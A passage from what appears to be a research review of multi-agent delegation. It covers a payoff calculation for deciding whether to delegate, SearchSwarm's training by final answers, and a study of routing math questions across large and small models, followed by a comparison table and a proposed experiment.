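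For such cases, Herrmann and colleagues recommend calculating the expected payoff in advance from what the principal believes about the agent's knowledge, aims and available options. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it would earn her 2 on average. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but his own payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. Over the 12 equally likely cases, letting Bob decide would earn Alice an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. The calculation is reliable only if Alice's beliefs about Bob are accurate.

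### What the experiments leave untested

In *SearchSwarm*, the sub-agents are copies of the main agent's model, so none is inherently better than another. Learning happens during training, which uses a sub-agent's work only if the final answer was correct and gives full credit to every agent involved. Suppose 80% of sub-agents' reports are right, and the final answer is correct 90% of the time after a right report and 50% after a wrong one. Selecting by the final answer then still leaves many wrong reports in the training data, reducing their share from 20% to 12%.

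Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, study an actual chain. A large model, A, can answer a school mathematics question or pass it to a smaller model, B, which can pass it to a still smaller one, C. A single coordinator learns which of the three routes to use over 1,000 rounds of 32 questions. It reached 98.2% accuracy at about half the cost of always using A, which scored 97.1%. The coordinator had up to three attempts per question and learned after each one whether the answer was right, so a delegator without an answer key couldn't expect the same accuracy. When the models could pass questions in any direction, the coordinator had 189 combinations of actions instead of three routes, and it did worse than it had with the simple chain, at a higher cost.

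| Study | Depth | Delay | Who sees which result | Do sub-agents learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues, two peers | 1 | None | The delegator sees every success and failure | No |
| Choi and colleagues, MACE | 1 | None | Each agent gets a score for its own revised answer | Yes, they learn whom to consult and revise their answers |
| Austin and colleagues | 1 | None | The model sees each option's average reward | No |
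| Guan and colleagues | 1 | Until the final vote | The router gets a score for each step | No |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 1 | None | The principal sees each payoff | No |
| *SearchSwarm* | 1 | Until the final answer | The developers select training data by the final answer | Only in later training |
| Lu and colleagues | Up to 2 handovers, one coordinator | None | The coordinator sees whether each attempt was right | No |

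None of these studies tests onward delegation in which each delegator learns separately and sees only the final result. BOAD doesn't either, because it uses a judge to evaluate each sub-agent.

The running example would be enough for a first test. Language models would play a and b, each seeing only whether its own past tasks had succeeded, and the executing agents would have fixed success rates. Over 1,000 tasks, a loss of about 46 successes, the earlier estimate for UCB1, would suggest that the models explore enough. A loss of about 200 would suggest that a had settled on c early.
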